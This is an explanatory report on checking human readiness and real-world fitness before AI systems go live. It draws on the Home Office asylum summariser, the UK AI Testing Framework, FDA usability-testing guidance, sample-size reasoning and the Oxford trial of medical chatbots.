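# Human readiness and real-world fitness as a check before AI systems go live

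## What is asked of an AI system before it goes live

Before an organisation puts an AI system into live use, it normally tests whether the software runs, how accurate the outputs are and how well the system withstands attack. A further check covers human readiness and real-world fitness. Human readiness is the degree to which the intended users and overseers can use the system safely and effectively. Real-world fitness is whether the system does its job in the actual service, with that service's users, workload and data. The check ends in a sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person or body that the system may enter live use, with any conditions.

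A system can pass its technical tests and still fail this check if users misread its output, trust it too much or too little, or cannot correct it. A tool now used in the British asylum system shows how this can happen.

### A summary with a fact missing

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, decides asylum claims. Since April 2026 its caseworkers have had a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation, which uses a large language model (a system that generates text) to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview. Transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. Suppose an applicant describes two arrests and the summary, though true in every sentence, mentions only the first. The caseworker must decide how closely to read the transcript, but nothing in the summary shows that the second arrest is missing.

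The tool had looked promising in a pilot, a period of live use limited to some staff. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. In a sample check, the share of sound decisions was similar in both groups. Technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete.

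Caseworkers saw only summaries that a specialist had already passed, so the pilot measured the tool's failure rate but showed very little about whether a caseworker would notice if a summary left out an arrest. The Home Office asked about over-reliance in 11 interviews, and no interviewee felt that the summary had influenced a decision. But people may not know what has influenced them, and the evaluation lists self-reporting among its limitations.

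A caseworker who suspected a gap would also have had trouble finding it, because the pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript. The designers left references out to keep the tool technically simple.

After the launch, Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. This is higher than the pilot's 9%, but the two figures may rest on different marking rules, so the difference may not mean that the tool got worse. The sample also covers only about 0.3% of the cases the Home Office handled in those months, by a campaign group's estimate.

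*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the ministry's description of its marking form. A summary fails if the specialist finds it unhelpful for getting to know the case, or scores it two or below for factual consistency. The specialist separately scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score. A fluent, accurate summary that omits the second arrest could therefore pass.

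The remaining safeguard is the caseworker. A member of Parliament asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from staff. In a written answer, *Asylum*, the minister (Norris, 2026) cited routine quality checks and the rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes slightly beyond the data, since a good summary may also help someone read the whole transcript faster. The pilot relied on caseworkers' own logs and could not distinguish faster reading from skipped reading.

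### Technical readiness and human readiness

A system is technically ready when it meets its specification for accuracy, speed, security and so on. Human readiness depends on the system together with the particular people using it and the conditions they work in. The same summariser might be ready for an experienced caseworker with a free afternoon but not for a new recruit with a long queue.

Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users reach specified goals with a system in a specified setting. In the asylum case, the goal is for a caseworker to understand the claim correctly while working at their desk with a normal caseload. The 23 minutes are evidence of efficiency but little evidence of effectiveness, which suffers if the caseworker thinks there was one arrest when there were two.

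Comprehension is whether a user can correctly say what an output means, how certain it is and what to do next. If a summary doesn't mention a second arrest and a caseworker concludes there wasn't one, the caseworker has misunderstood what a summary is, even if the screen is clear and easy to use.

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In the pilot, 23% of users said that they were not fully confident in the summaries. Reliance is whether a user accepts, changes or rejects an output. Trust and reliance do not always match, since someone who doubts the tool may still accept its outputs at the end of a long day, while someone who likes it may check every line out of habit. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting outputs that are right and rejecting those that are wrong, so a rise in trust is an improvement only if the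 outputs are accurate enough to justify it.

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, check, override or stop a system. For the summariser, these include the duty to read all the evidence, the specialists' sampling and an inbox where caseworkers can report problems. Even when such arrangements are formally in place, they can fail if the people involved lack the time or information to act.

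### The AI Testing Framework

The UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of people who test software in public bodies, states this check most directly. According to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), the community held a workshop in March 2025 and released a test version of its AI Testing Framework that June, reasoning that AI systems may work well in a lab but fail in real conditions. The framework's text is *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025) by Boban, who chairs the community. Its reviewers included test specialists from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions and NHS England.

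The framework is voluntary. Boban describes it as a shared baseline that departments can adapt, with more rigorous testing where a system could do more harm. The NHS Business Services Authority is considering its own framework on the same model, according to its *Testing AI*. In the United States, NIST opened a draft with a related purpose, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), to public comment. The draft sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

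Boban distinguishes testing, evaluation and assurance. Testing checks the whole system, including its infrastructure, data flows and user interface. Evaluation assesses the AI model inside it against agreed qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Assurance is the resulting confidence that the system is safe, fair and accountable. The same text also says that testing generates evidence and evaluation interprets it, a slightly different division that is more useful here. In asylum work, for example, specialists who compare summaries with transcripts and count the missing facts are testing. Deciding whether that number is tolerable is evaluation. A senior official then needs assurance before approving the launch.

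Verification confirms that a system matches its specified requirements, and validation confirms that it is fit for its intended use in real conditions. If the requirement for a summariser were "no false statements, two pages at most", the summary with one arrest would pass verification but fail validation, because a caseworker needs to know about both arrests.

### The last steps before launch

The eighth of the framework's nine test modules combines user acceptance testing with ethical review. Boban calls it "the final gate before deployment". At this stage, according to the framework, "the focus shifts from technical readiness to real world fitness". The module tests whether people find the system usable, understandable and trustworthy, and whether oversight bodies can sign off on its responsible deployment. A team that completes it should be highly confident that real users can work with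 the system safely and effectively.

In a user acceptance test, intended users carry out real tasks to decide whether a system is fit to enter service. The practice comes from ordinary software, where it follows tests of technical correctness, according to the University of Notre Dame's *User Acceptance Testing (UAT)*. In Boban's invented example of a result, 90% of users complete the task without errors, satisfaction averages 4.2 out of 5, and users find the explanations confusing in three cases out of ten.

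The value of such a result depends on the tasks. If every summary in the test is complete, a 90% success rate does not show whether caseworkers would notice omissions. To learn whether they would catch the missing arrest, the testers would have to include summaries with known gaps and count how many the caseworkers found. In another written answer under the same title, Norris told Parliament that the asylum summariser had undergone user acceptance testing, but gave no tasks, pass mark or results. An outsider cannot tell from that statement alone whether the testing covered omissions.

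Boban recommends the test, especially for tools with a user interface, but the framework does not make it compulsory. The Australian Government's *Statement 30* requires agencies to run user acceptance tests with diverse end users, in their operating contexts and in real-world scenarios.

Ethical review is harder to turn into a test, since "treat applicants fairly" has no obvious pass mark. *RAI Acceptance Testing*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes that a team write each ethical requirement as a short user story, attach a measurable acceptance criterion, and record how each problem was resolved and by whom. For the summariser, one story might be that an applicant needs the summary to include every account of harm. The criterion could be the share of these accounts that the summary includes, which the team could compare across nationalities.

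The results go into a test report with a go/no-go recommendation. In Boban's scheme, the recommendation can be to proceed, proceed with a few conditions, or hold the system back for rework. If the team cannot fix an ethical or safety problem, the governing body must explicitly accept it, which makes someone responsible for a known defect that might otherwise only be listed in an appendix.

An operational acceptance test follows, to establish whether the organisation can run the system safely from day to day. Besides the usual matters of access rights, incident response and backup, Boban asks for these controls:

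- a manual override, with a measure of the override rate, the share of outputs that human reviewers change or reject;
- an emergency stop and a way to fall back to manual work, with a measure of the time a full shutdown takes;
- a means of undoing decisions, with a measure of how often people reverse them.

These controls suit a system that makes decisions and must be adapted for one that writes summaries. If a caseworker ignores a bad summary without reporting it, there is no override to count. The nearest equivalent is the number of reports sent to the reporting inbox. Illingworth says it received seven in four months, which could mean that the summaries were good or that staff were too busy to report bad ones. To undo a faulty summary that has already influenced a refusal, the ministry must be able to find and reopen that decision as well as delete the file. Falling back to manual work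 requires people who can still do it, and Boban warns that automation may erode the skills of the staff who serve as a safety backstop.

The last document before launch is the final approval record, which may be meeting minutes or a signed form. It shows that the approving group examined the evidence and takes responsibility for the launch. Later material in this field adds legal duties to approve and a Human Readiness Level scale for grading the evidence. The date on the record is also useful because accounts of when a system went live can conflict. On 28 April 2026, Norris told Parliament in one answer that the summariser was not yet operational and in another that it had become operational on 27 April.

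Boban's sample launch checklist also includes an entry in the government's public register of algorithms. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* points out that neither of the Home Office's two asylum tools had an entry by October 2026. Illingworth quotes the ministry as saying that development began before the register became mandatory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

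### The people involved

In the asylum case, the user is the caseworker and the person affected is the applicant. With a public assistant such as GOV.UK Chat, one person is often both. The asylum applicant is most likely to notice that an arrest is missing from the summary. But according to the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the ministry to suspend the tools, applicants do not learn that the ministry has used AI in their case and cannot see or correct the summary.

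A reviewer checks the system's outputs. The reviewer may be a separate specialist, as in the Home Office's sampling, or the user, who then has to check the tool while doing the work. The provider develops or supplies the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. For the asylum tools, OpenAI supplies the underlying model and the Home Office is the deployer. A provider can test a model on thousands of documents without involving a caseworker, so evidence about the actual service has to come largely from the deployer.

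The accountable owner is the person or board that answers for the decision to launch. In Boban's scheme, senior responsible owners and governance boards make the go/no-go decision. In practice, responsibility is often less clear. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) describes a study in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils about AI note-taking tools. The social workers' views on who was responsible for oversight varied widely, and councils put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people when they assessed the tools. When nobody has settled who owns the risk, it tends to fall on the user. Social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors in the notes, according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

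An outside regulator or inspector can examine the launch independently. For asylum, this is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for more information about the tools while drawing up future inspection topics. The Home Office responded that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only assist them. This argument relies on human oversight, so it holds only if caseworkers notice when a summary is wrong.

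An accountable owner could use several kinds of evidence to find that out about the asylum summariser. Each kind answers a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Usability test or user acceptance test | Can caseworkers carry out their real tasks with the summaries, and where do they go wrong? |
| Experiment on comprehension | Do caseworkers understand what a summary covers and what it may leave out? |
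| Experiment with known errors | How often do reviewers catch a missing fact? |
| Survey | How far do caseworkers, applicants or the public say they trust the tool? |
| Silent trial (live cases, with the output hidden from those who decide) | How accurate are the summaries on current cases? |
| Pilot | What changes in speed and quality when some caseworkers use the tool? |
| Record of human review | How often do staff correct, reject or report summaries after launch? |
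| Approval document | Who allowed the launch, on what evidence and with what conditions? |

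## Usability tests with the people who will use the system

In a usability test, people who will use a system carry out realistic tasks with it while an observer notes where they go wrong. Makers of medical devices have developed the method furthest, because a nurse who misreads an infusion pump can seriously harm a patient. Most of their practice also applies to a tool like the asylum summariser, although some of its assumptions do not hold for AI.

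In the United States, the main text is *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The guidance makes recommendations that do not bind manufacturers. The international counterpart is IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. European and British regulators widely accept it, according to Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023).

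The FDA reissued its human factors guidance for medical devices in August 2026. The consultancy article *Revised Human Factors Guidance*, by Research Collective, lists the changes as updated definitions, a shorter documentation section and the removal of a report template. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) confirms that the expectations for testing did not change.

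### Running a test

The team begins by dividing the intended users into groups. The FDA treats groups as distinct if they differ in ways that would affect how they use the device, or if they perform different tasks on it. Doctors and patients who use the same device are separate groups. For the asylum summariser, new and experienced caseworkers might be separate groups too. The maker's employees should not take part unless they are the only users, because they could bias the result.

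Next, the team identifies the critical tasks, which the FDA defines as those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all. The FDA uses the severity of the harm as its criterion because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate, and many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. Noticing that an asylum summary omits an arrest is probably a critical task, but opening the summary is not. The team must define success for each task before the test starts.

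The setting should be realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use. For a medical device, that can mean dim lighting, several alarms at once and frequent distractions. A test with caseworkers would need a full-length transcript and a queue of other claims. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or even several days before the test, because people forget what they have learned. If real users will get no training, participants should get none either.

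During the test, the observer keeps out of the way and records use errors, repeated attempts, signs of confusion and close calls, where a participant makes a potentially harmful mistake but recovers in time. Completion time counts as a measure of success only where speed matters clinically, as with a defibrillator.

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, by a user that leads to a result the maker did not intend and the user did not expect. The FDA's 2016 definition excludes results caused solely by a device failure. With AI, use errors and device failures often occur together. If a summary omits an arrest and the caseworker does not notice, both the software and the human check on it have failed. The FDA recognises hazards that involve both device failure and use. A team that records every such case as a model error loses evidence about its users.

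Testers have to ask open, neutral questions about what observation cannot show, such as whether a user understands that a summary may be incomplete. Every session also ends with an interview in which the participant explains each error. According to the FDA, interviews can supplement observation but not replace it, because a participant may make several errors without noticing any of them and have no complaints.

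### From an error to a redesign

After the sessions, the team looks for the cause of each error. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, three participants start to flush an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The observers see the error but cannot tell why it happened. In interviews, the three participants say that the options on the screen confused them. Two others, who made no error, mention the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the error or reports confusion.

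The FDA ranks a design that makes the error impossible or less likely as the best remedy, followed by protective measures such as alerts. Instructions and training come last, because people forget them or do not have them available when needed. If a test reveals serious errors and the manufacturer proposes more training, it must supply data showing that the training works.

For the summariser, a design remedy might be to link each statement to the relevant page of the transcript and list the pages the summary does not draw on. The rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence is among the weakest remedies, since it depends on people remembering it and having time to follow it.

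Some errors remain after redesign. In another of the FDA's examples, several participants skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning and understand the risk, but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because further changes to the interface would probably not help and the meter's benefits outweigh the risk. An organisation could make a similar case for an AI tool whose users know they should check the source but do not, although it would have to show that it had tried to make checking easier.

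The FDA also allows a team to set aside errors that the test itself caused. Its example is a participant who does not check a component's expiry date because they do not expect a test to include expired parts. This exception needs care with AI, because a participant who misses an error after assuming the summaries would be accurate may well make the same assumption at work.

### Finding faults and showing fitness

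Testers run a formative test to find faults while the design can still change. They may use an unfinished prototype and ask participants to think aloud. The results guide the redesign, but they do not apply directly to the final product, and the FDA warns against using them to estimate how often a problem will occur.

A summative test is meant to show that the finished product is fit for use. The FDA's version, human factors validation testing, requires representative users, the final interface, realistic conditions and every critical task. Having participants think aloud is not acceptable, because people do not normally work that way. Formative tests are optional, but Emergo by UL says devices rarely pass validation without at least one round.

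Even the summative test has no numerical pass mark under the FDA's approach. The team investigates each error that could cause serious harm, even if only one participant made it. By this standard, the team in the UK framework's invented example could not rely on its 90% success rate until it had examined the other 10%. If it then rewrote the explanations that users found confusing, the 90% would no longer apply to the product it was about to launch.

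### Scores for usability

The three measures of usability come from the international standard ISO 9241-11. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals, efficiency is the time and effort they spend, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations. For the summariser, a team could record the share of caseworkers who find both arrests, the minutes they spend on each claim and their answers to a questionnaire.

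The best-known questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, which the British engineer John Brooke devised in 1986. It has ten statements, and users rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5. The odd-numbered statements are favourable ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. The scoring rule takes account of this:

- for each odd-numbered statement, subtract 1 from the rating;
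- for each even-numbered statement, subtract the rating from 5;
- add the ten results and multiply by 2.5.

The score runs from 0 to 100. If someone rates every favourable statement 4 and every unfavourable statement 2, each of the ten statements earns 3 points, and the total of 30 points converts to a score of 75. Scores average about 68 across published studies, so 75 is somewhat better than usual. The score is not a percentage, so 75 does not mean that 75% of tasks succeeded.

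The scale costs little to use and makes products easy to compare, but it measures only what users think of a system, not whether they completed the task correctly, whether the output was right or what harm a mistake could do. One of the favourable statements is that the user felt very confident using the system. A caseworker who misses an arrest without realising it has no reason to disagree, so misplaced confidence can raise the score. A low score also does not show which part of the screen needs work. Trust questionnaires are a separate family of measures, but they also rely on self-report.

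### How many people to test

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants in each distinct user group, and more for some types of device. It relies partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, who recorded the problems that 60 people had with one piece of software and then examined smaller samples of those people. Samples of five found 86% of the known problems on average, but the worst sample found only 55%. With 15 people, the average was 97% and the worst was 90%. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average by only two points.

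These percentages cover only the problems that came up among the 60 people, so they leave out any problem too rare to affect one of them. For rare problems, a formula is more informative. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, each participant has a 1 − *p* chance of not meeting it, so the chance that at least one of *n* participants meets it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of users affected | 5 participants | 15 participants | 30 participants | 99 participants |
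|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% | over 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% | 63% |

Fifteen participants are likely to reveal a problem that affects one user in ten, but will probably miss one that affects one in a hundred. In a service that handles 50,000 cases a year, a 1% problem would affect 500 of them. The FDA warns that the formula behind these estimates rests on unrealistic assumptions. It assumes that all users are equally likely to meet a problem, although their skill, experience and working conditions vary, and that meeting one problem does not affect the chance of meeting another.

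By the same reasoning, a small test in which nobody fails is weak evidence that failures are rare. If none of 15 participants fails a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹⁵ equals 0.05. With no failures among 99 participants (the number of remote usability tests run on GOV.UK Chat), the limit falls to about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of participants gives a close approximation.

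When some participants fail, the test gives a range for the true success rate. If 27 of 30 participants succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 97%. With 270 successes out of 300, it narrows to between 86% and 93%. An approver therefore needs to know the number of participants to interpret the 90%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for volunteers who are more capable than the real users or tasks that are too easy.

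Fifteen people per group is a reasonable number for the FDA's purpose, which is to find and remove faults in an interface, but it is far too few to show that serious errors are rare.

### People whom a convenient sample leaves out

A random sample can easily miss people with a disability. If one user in ten has dyslexia, there is a 21% chance that a random group of 15 will include nobody with dyslexia. The team therefore has to recruit such users deliberately, and the FDA recommends including people with the limitations that patients are likely to have. For example, diabetes can damage eyesight and the nerves, so a test of a glucose meter should include people with poor eyesight and people with nerve damage.

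Under the guidance, a manufacturer that chooses not to accommodate users who lack certain abilities can state on the label which abilities the device requires. A public service does not have this option, since it cannot exclude people with poor eyesight from claiming benefits.

The UK's AI Testing Framework asks teams to test every user interface against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.2, level AA, the technical standard behind British accessibility rules for public bodies. This audit checks, for example, whether a screen reader works with the page. A chatbot could pass it and still give answers that many people cannot follow. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* warns that AI may rely on users reading and writing fluently, which excludes some people with dyslexia or learning disabilities. It also notes that some systems lack voice input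 or text-to-speech, or cannot adjust their language level. Teams can only find out whether the people affected can get a usable answer by testing the system with them.

The way a team recruits can exclude users with low digital confidence. Someone who struggles with online forms is unlikely to sign up for a remote test that begins with a video link. A team can reach these users through libraries, advice centres or telephone helplines, and can let them bring the relative or adviser who normally helps. Their critical tasks may differ too. A less confident user who gets an odd answer may accept it or give up instead of rephrasing the question as an experienced user would, so the test should include finding a human to speak to.

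### What changes when the product is an AI system

Unlike an infusion pump, which shows the same screen whenever someone presses the same button, a language model may summarize the same transcript differently each time. In a test with live output, one participant might receive a good summary and the next a poor one, so the team could not easily tell whether the person or the summary caused a failure. Giving everyone the same saved outputs solves that problem but leaves out the variation that users will meet in practice. A sound plan needs both saved outputs to compare users and repeated live runs to explore the range of outputs.

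Live output is also a poor test of error handling because errors appear in it by chance. Suppose one summary in ten omits an important fact and half of all caseworkers would fail to notice. If each participant reads one summary, each session has a 5% chance of showing a missed omission, and a test with 15 people has only a 54% chance of showing even one. If all the summaries happen to be correct, the chance is zero however many people take part. Planting an omission in every participant's summary raises the chance of seeing at least one miss above 99.9%.

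The planted errors should resemble those the system really makes. Participants should also see correct outputs, because otherwise they may learn to reject everything, which would look like vigilance. A test with fifteen people can show that users miss a certain kind of omission and help explain why. Measuring how often users miss it requires the larger experiments with planted errors that researchers run on human reviewers.

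A provider may also replace the model after the test. The UK framework asks teams to repeat their tests of a model whenever it changes. For usability, an update matters most if it changes what users see or the mistakes they have to catch. An improved summariser might stop inventing facts, which a caseworker could spot by checking the transcript, but still leave out real ones. Its summaries would be more accurate overall, but the remaining errors would be harder to notice. A test of the old version would not reveal this, even if the screen looked the same.

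### What the FDA expects of AI devices

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA calls for the full validation test when a device has critical tasks. For other devices, it suggests ways to show that users can find the information they need, interpret it and apply it in actual clinical decisions. For example, a small clinical study could record how users interpreted the AI's output and what they did next.

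The draft emphasizes this because users often cannot check whether an AI recommendation is appropriate. Even a full description of a complex model may not explain its result. The FDA expects checking to be harder when users have little training in interpreting model outputs, must act urgently, or use a model that changes over time. It also cautions that tools meant to explain a model can seriously mislead people, so the maker should test the explanations on the intended users as well.

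This guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year and also plans draft guidance on generative AI.

A separate FDA guidance, final since May 2026, covers how much human factors evidence a manufacturer must submit. The agency's town hall presentation *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) describes the guidance's three categories. A change that does not affect use needs only a conclusion and a short summary. If use changes but no critical task is affected, or there is another good reason not to submit a new validation test, the manufacturer explains its reasoning. Other cases require a full report with test results.

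One of the officials' examples is software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm and leaves the interface, users and labelling unchanged, so it only has to submit the short summary. But a doctor who sees the software improve may search less carefully, and the lesions it still misses may be the hardest to see. The officials stressed that the categories determine what a manufacturer submits and do not lower the standard of testing. Whether a manufacturer tests for this change in behaviour therefore depends largely on its own risk analysis.

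The FDA lets manufacturers obtain advance approval for planned changes to an AI device through a predetermined change control plan. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the agency issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025. Such a plan could specify which updates will trigger a new usability test.

Generative AI is even harder to test this way. In August 2026 the FDA acknowledged in a discussion paper that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional testing. The agency is considering an evaluation loosely based on how doctors qualify (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). It would assess the finished device as users encounter it, not just the underlying model. Usability testing also covers the whole device, so a good model behind a misleading screen would fail.

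*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the proposed benchmark tests. They would include repeated runs, paraphrased questions and long conversations. One element covers comprehension and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong. Actors playing patients could also try the device, which would come close to a simulated-use test. Functions for patients might rank as riskier than the same functions for doctors, because patients cannot check the output.

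The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics favours the exchange, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. This is a good argument about the model, but the monitoring methods it describes are repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled inputs and outputs, and checks for performance drift. None of these directly records whether a user understood an output or acted on it correctly, so they are a weak substitute for watching people use the device.

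The discussion paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, it drew more than 500 comments, and respondents disagreed about how the agency should proceed.

### A proposed standard for people and AI together

Outside medicine, no equally established procedure exists for testing AI with its users. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), an American professional body, wants to create one called Human-AI Systems Test and Evaluation, or HAISTE. HFES's *Proposed Standard* (2025) would require testers to examine how well people can work with the system to reach their goals, whether they detect and handle its errors, and whether its presence changes their own performance in unintended ways.

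The second requirement would make it hard to approve a system just because its outputs are correct. The planned contents include test scenarios, measures, training and a way of matching tests to Human Readiness Levels as a system develops. Testing would continue after launch as the AI changes. The scope includes people affected by an AI system, so it could cover asylum applicants as well as caseworkers. It excludes tests of the AI alone, software security, privacy and legal compliance, which an approver would have to check separately.

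The working group began in October 2024 and had 12 members when HFES published the proposal in August 2025. Their expertise covers military systems, aviation, shipping, road and rail transport and general applications, but HFES does not mention health care or public services. HAISTE is not yet a standard that deployers can apply. In January 2026, the American Society for Nondestructive Testing's *In Development* list showed it as BSR/HFES 900-202x, with the last digit of the year undecided.

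## Experiments on whether people understand AI output

A usability test with 15 people can reveal that users misread an answer. To find out whether a system leaves people better informed than they would have been without it, researchers need a larger experiment with a comparison group and questions that have right answers. The main example for AI that advises the public is a University of Oxford medical trial in which chatbots could identify the conditions almost perfectly but did not help the people who consulted them.

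### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, imagined having it at home and decided what to do. The ten scenarios included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). The descriptions contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

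The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses.

Participants chose which service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right option for each. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

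The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the same two questions, with no human involved. The table compares the results. The control group's scores come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | n/a |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | n/a |
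| Participant names one in the final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 47% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | n/a |
| Participant chooses the right service | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right service, and most participants in every group chose wrongly. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

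The choice of service matters more to a patient's safety than the fall from about 95% to 35%, which attracted most of the attention. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right service in only 56% of cases on average, so a user who followed their advice perfectly would still have gone to the wrong place almost half the time.

### Where the information went missing

The table shows roughly where accuracy on medical conditions was lost. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when working alone, but in only about 69% of conversations with users, a drop of 26 percentage points. At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

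The first loss arose largely because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the right answer was gallstones.

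The newspaper calls this user error, which is a little unfair, since patients often do not know which symptoms matter and in a clinic it is the doctor's job to ask. Medical benchmarks skip this step because they start from a case that someone has already organized. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

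Two participants had the same scenario, which described bleeding around the brain, a condition that can kill. Both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat the two messages as nearly the same and the advice as inconsistent. But the sudden onset was an important clue, and a doctor who heard the shorter version would probably have asked about it.

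The second loss came after the chatbot had answered. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Participants were therefore only slightly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. One participant, asked to justify a choice, replied that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

This part of the trial does not separate comprehension from belief. A participant who understood but disbelieved a correct suggestion would get the same score as one who misread it. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to ask participants what the chatbot had said as well as what they concluded.

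### Why exam questions and simulated users missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested models on 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that the models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Exam questions supply the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so they don't test either of the steps at which the trial's participants lost information.

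The researchers also tested whether simulated users, language models that play the part of a person, could stand in for real participants. They repeated the trial with GPT-4o as the patient, told it to use lay language and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right service 57% of the time, well above the real participants on both measures.

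A team could not simply adjust for the simulation's overly high scores, because the simulation also failed to show which scenarios were difficult. Across the scenarios, simulated and human scores for the conditions were unrelated. Scores for the choice of service were weakly related, and where simulated patients scored ten points higher, real people scored only two or three points higher. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

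Later studies found similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and were rarely frustrated or ambiguous, which made the tasks easier for the AI under test. They also rated the AI higher than people did.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A public service that relied on such simulations could therefore miss the problems of people it already serves badly.

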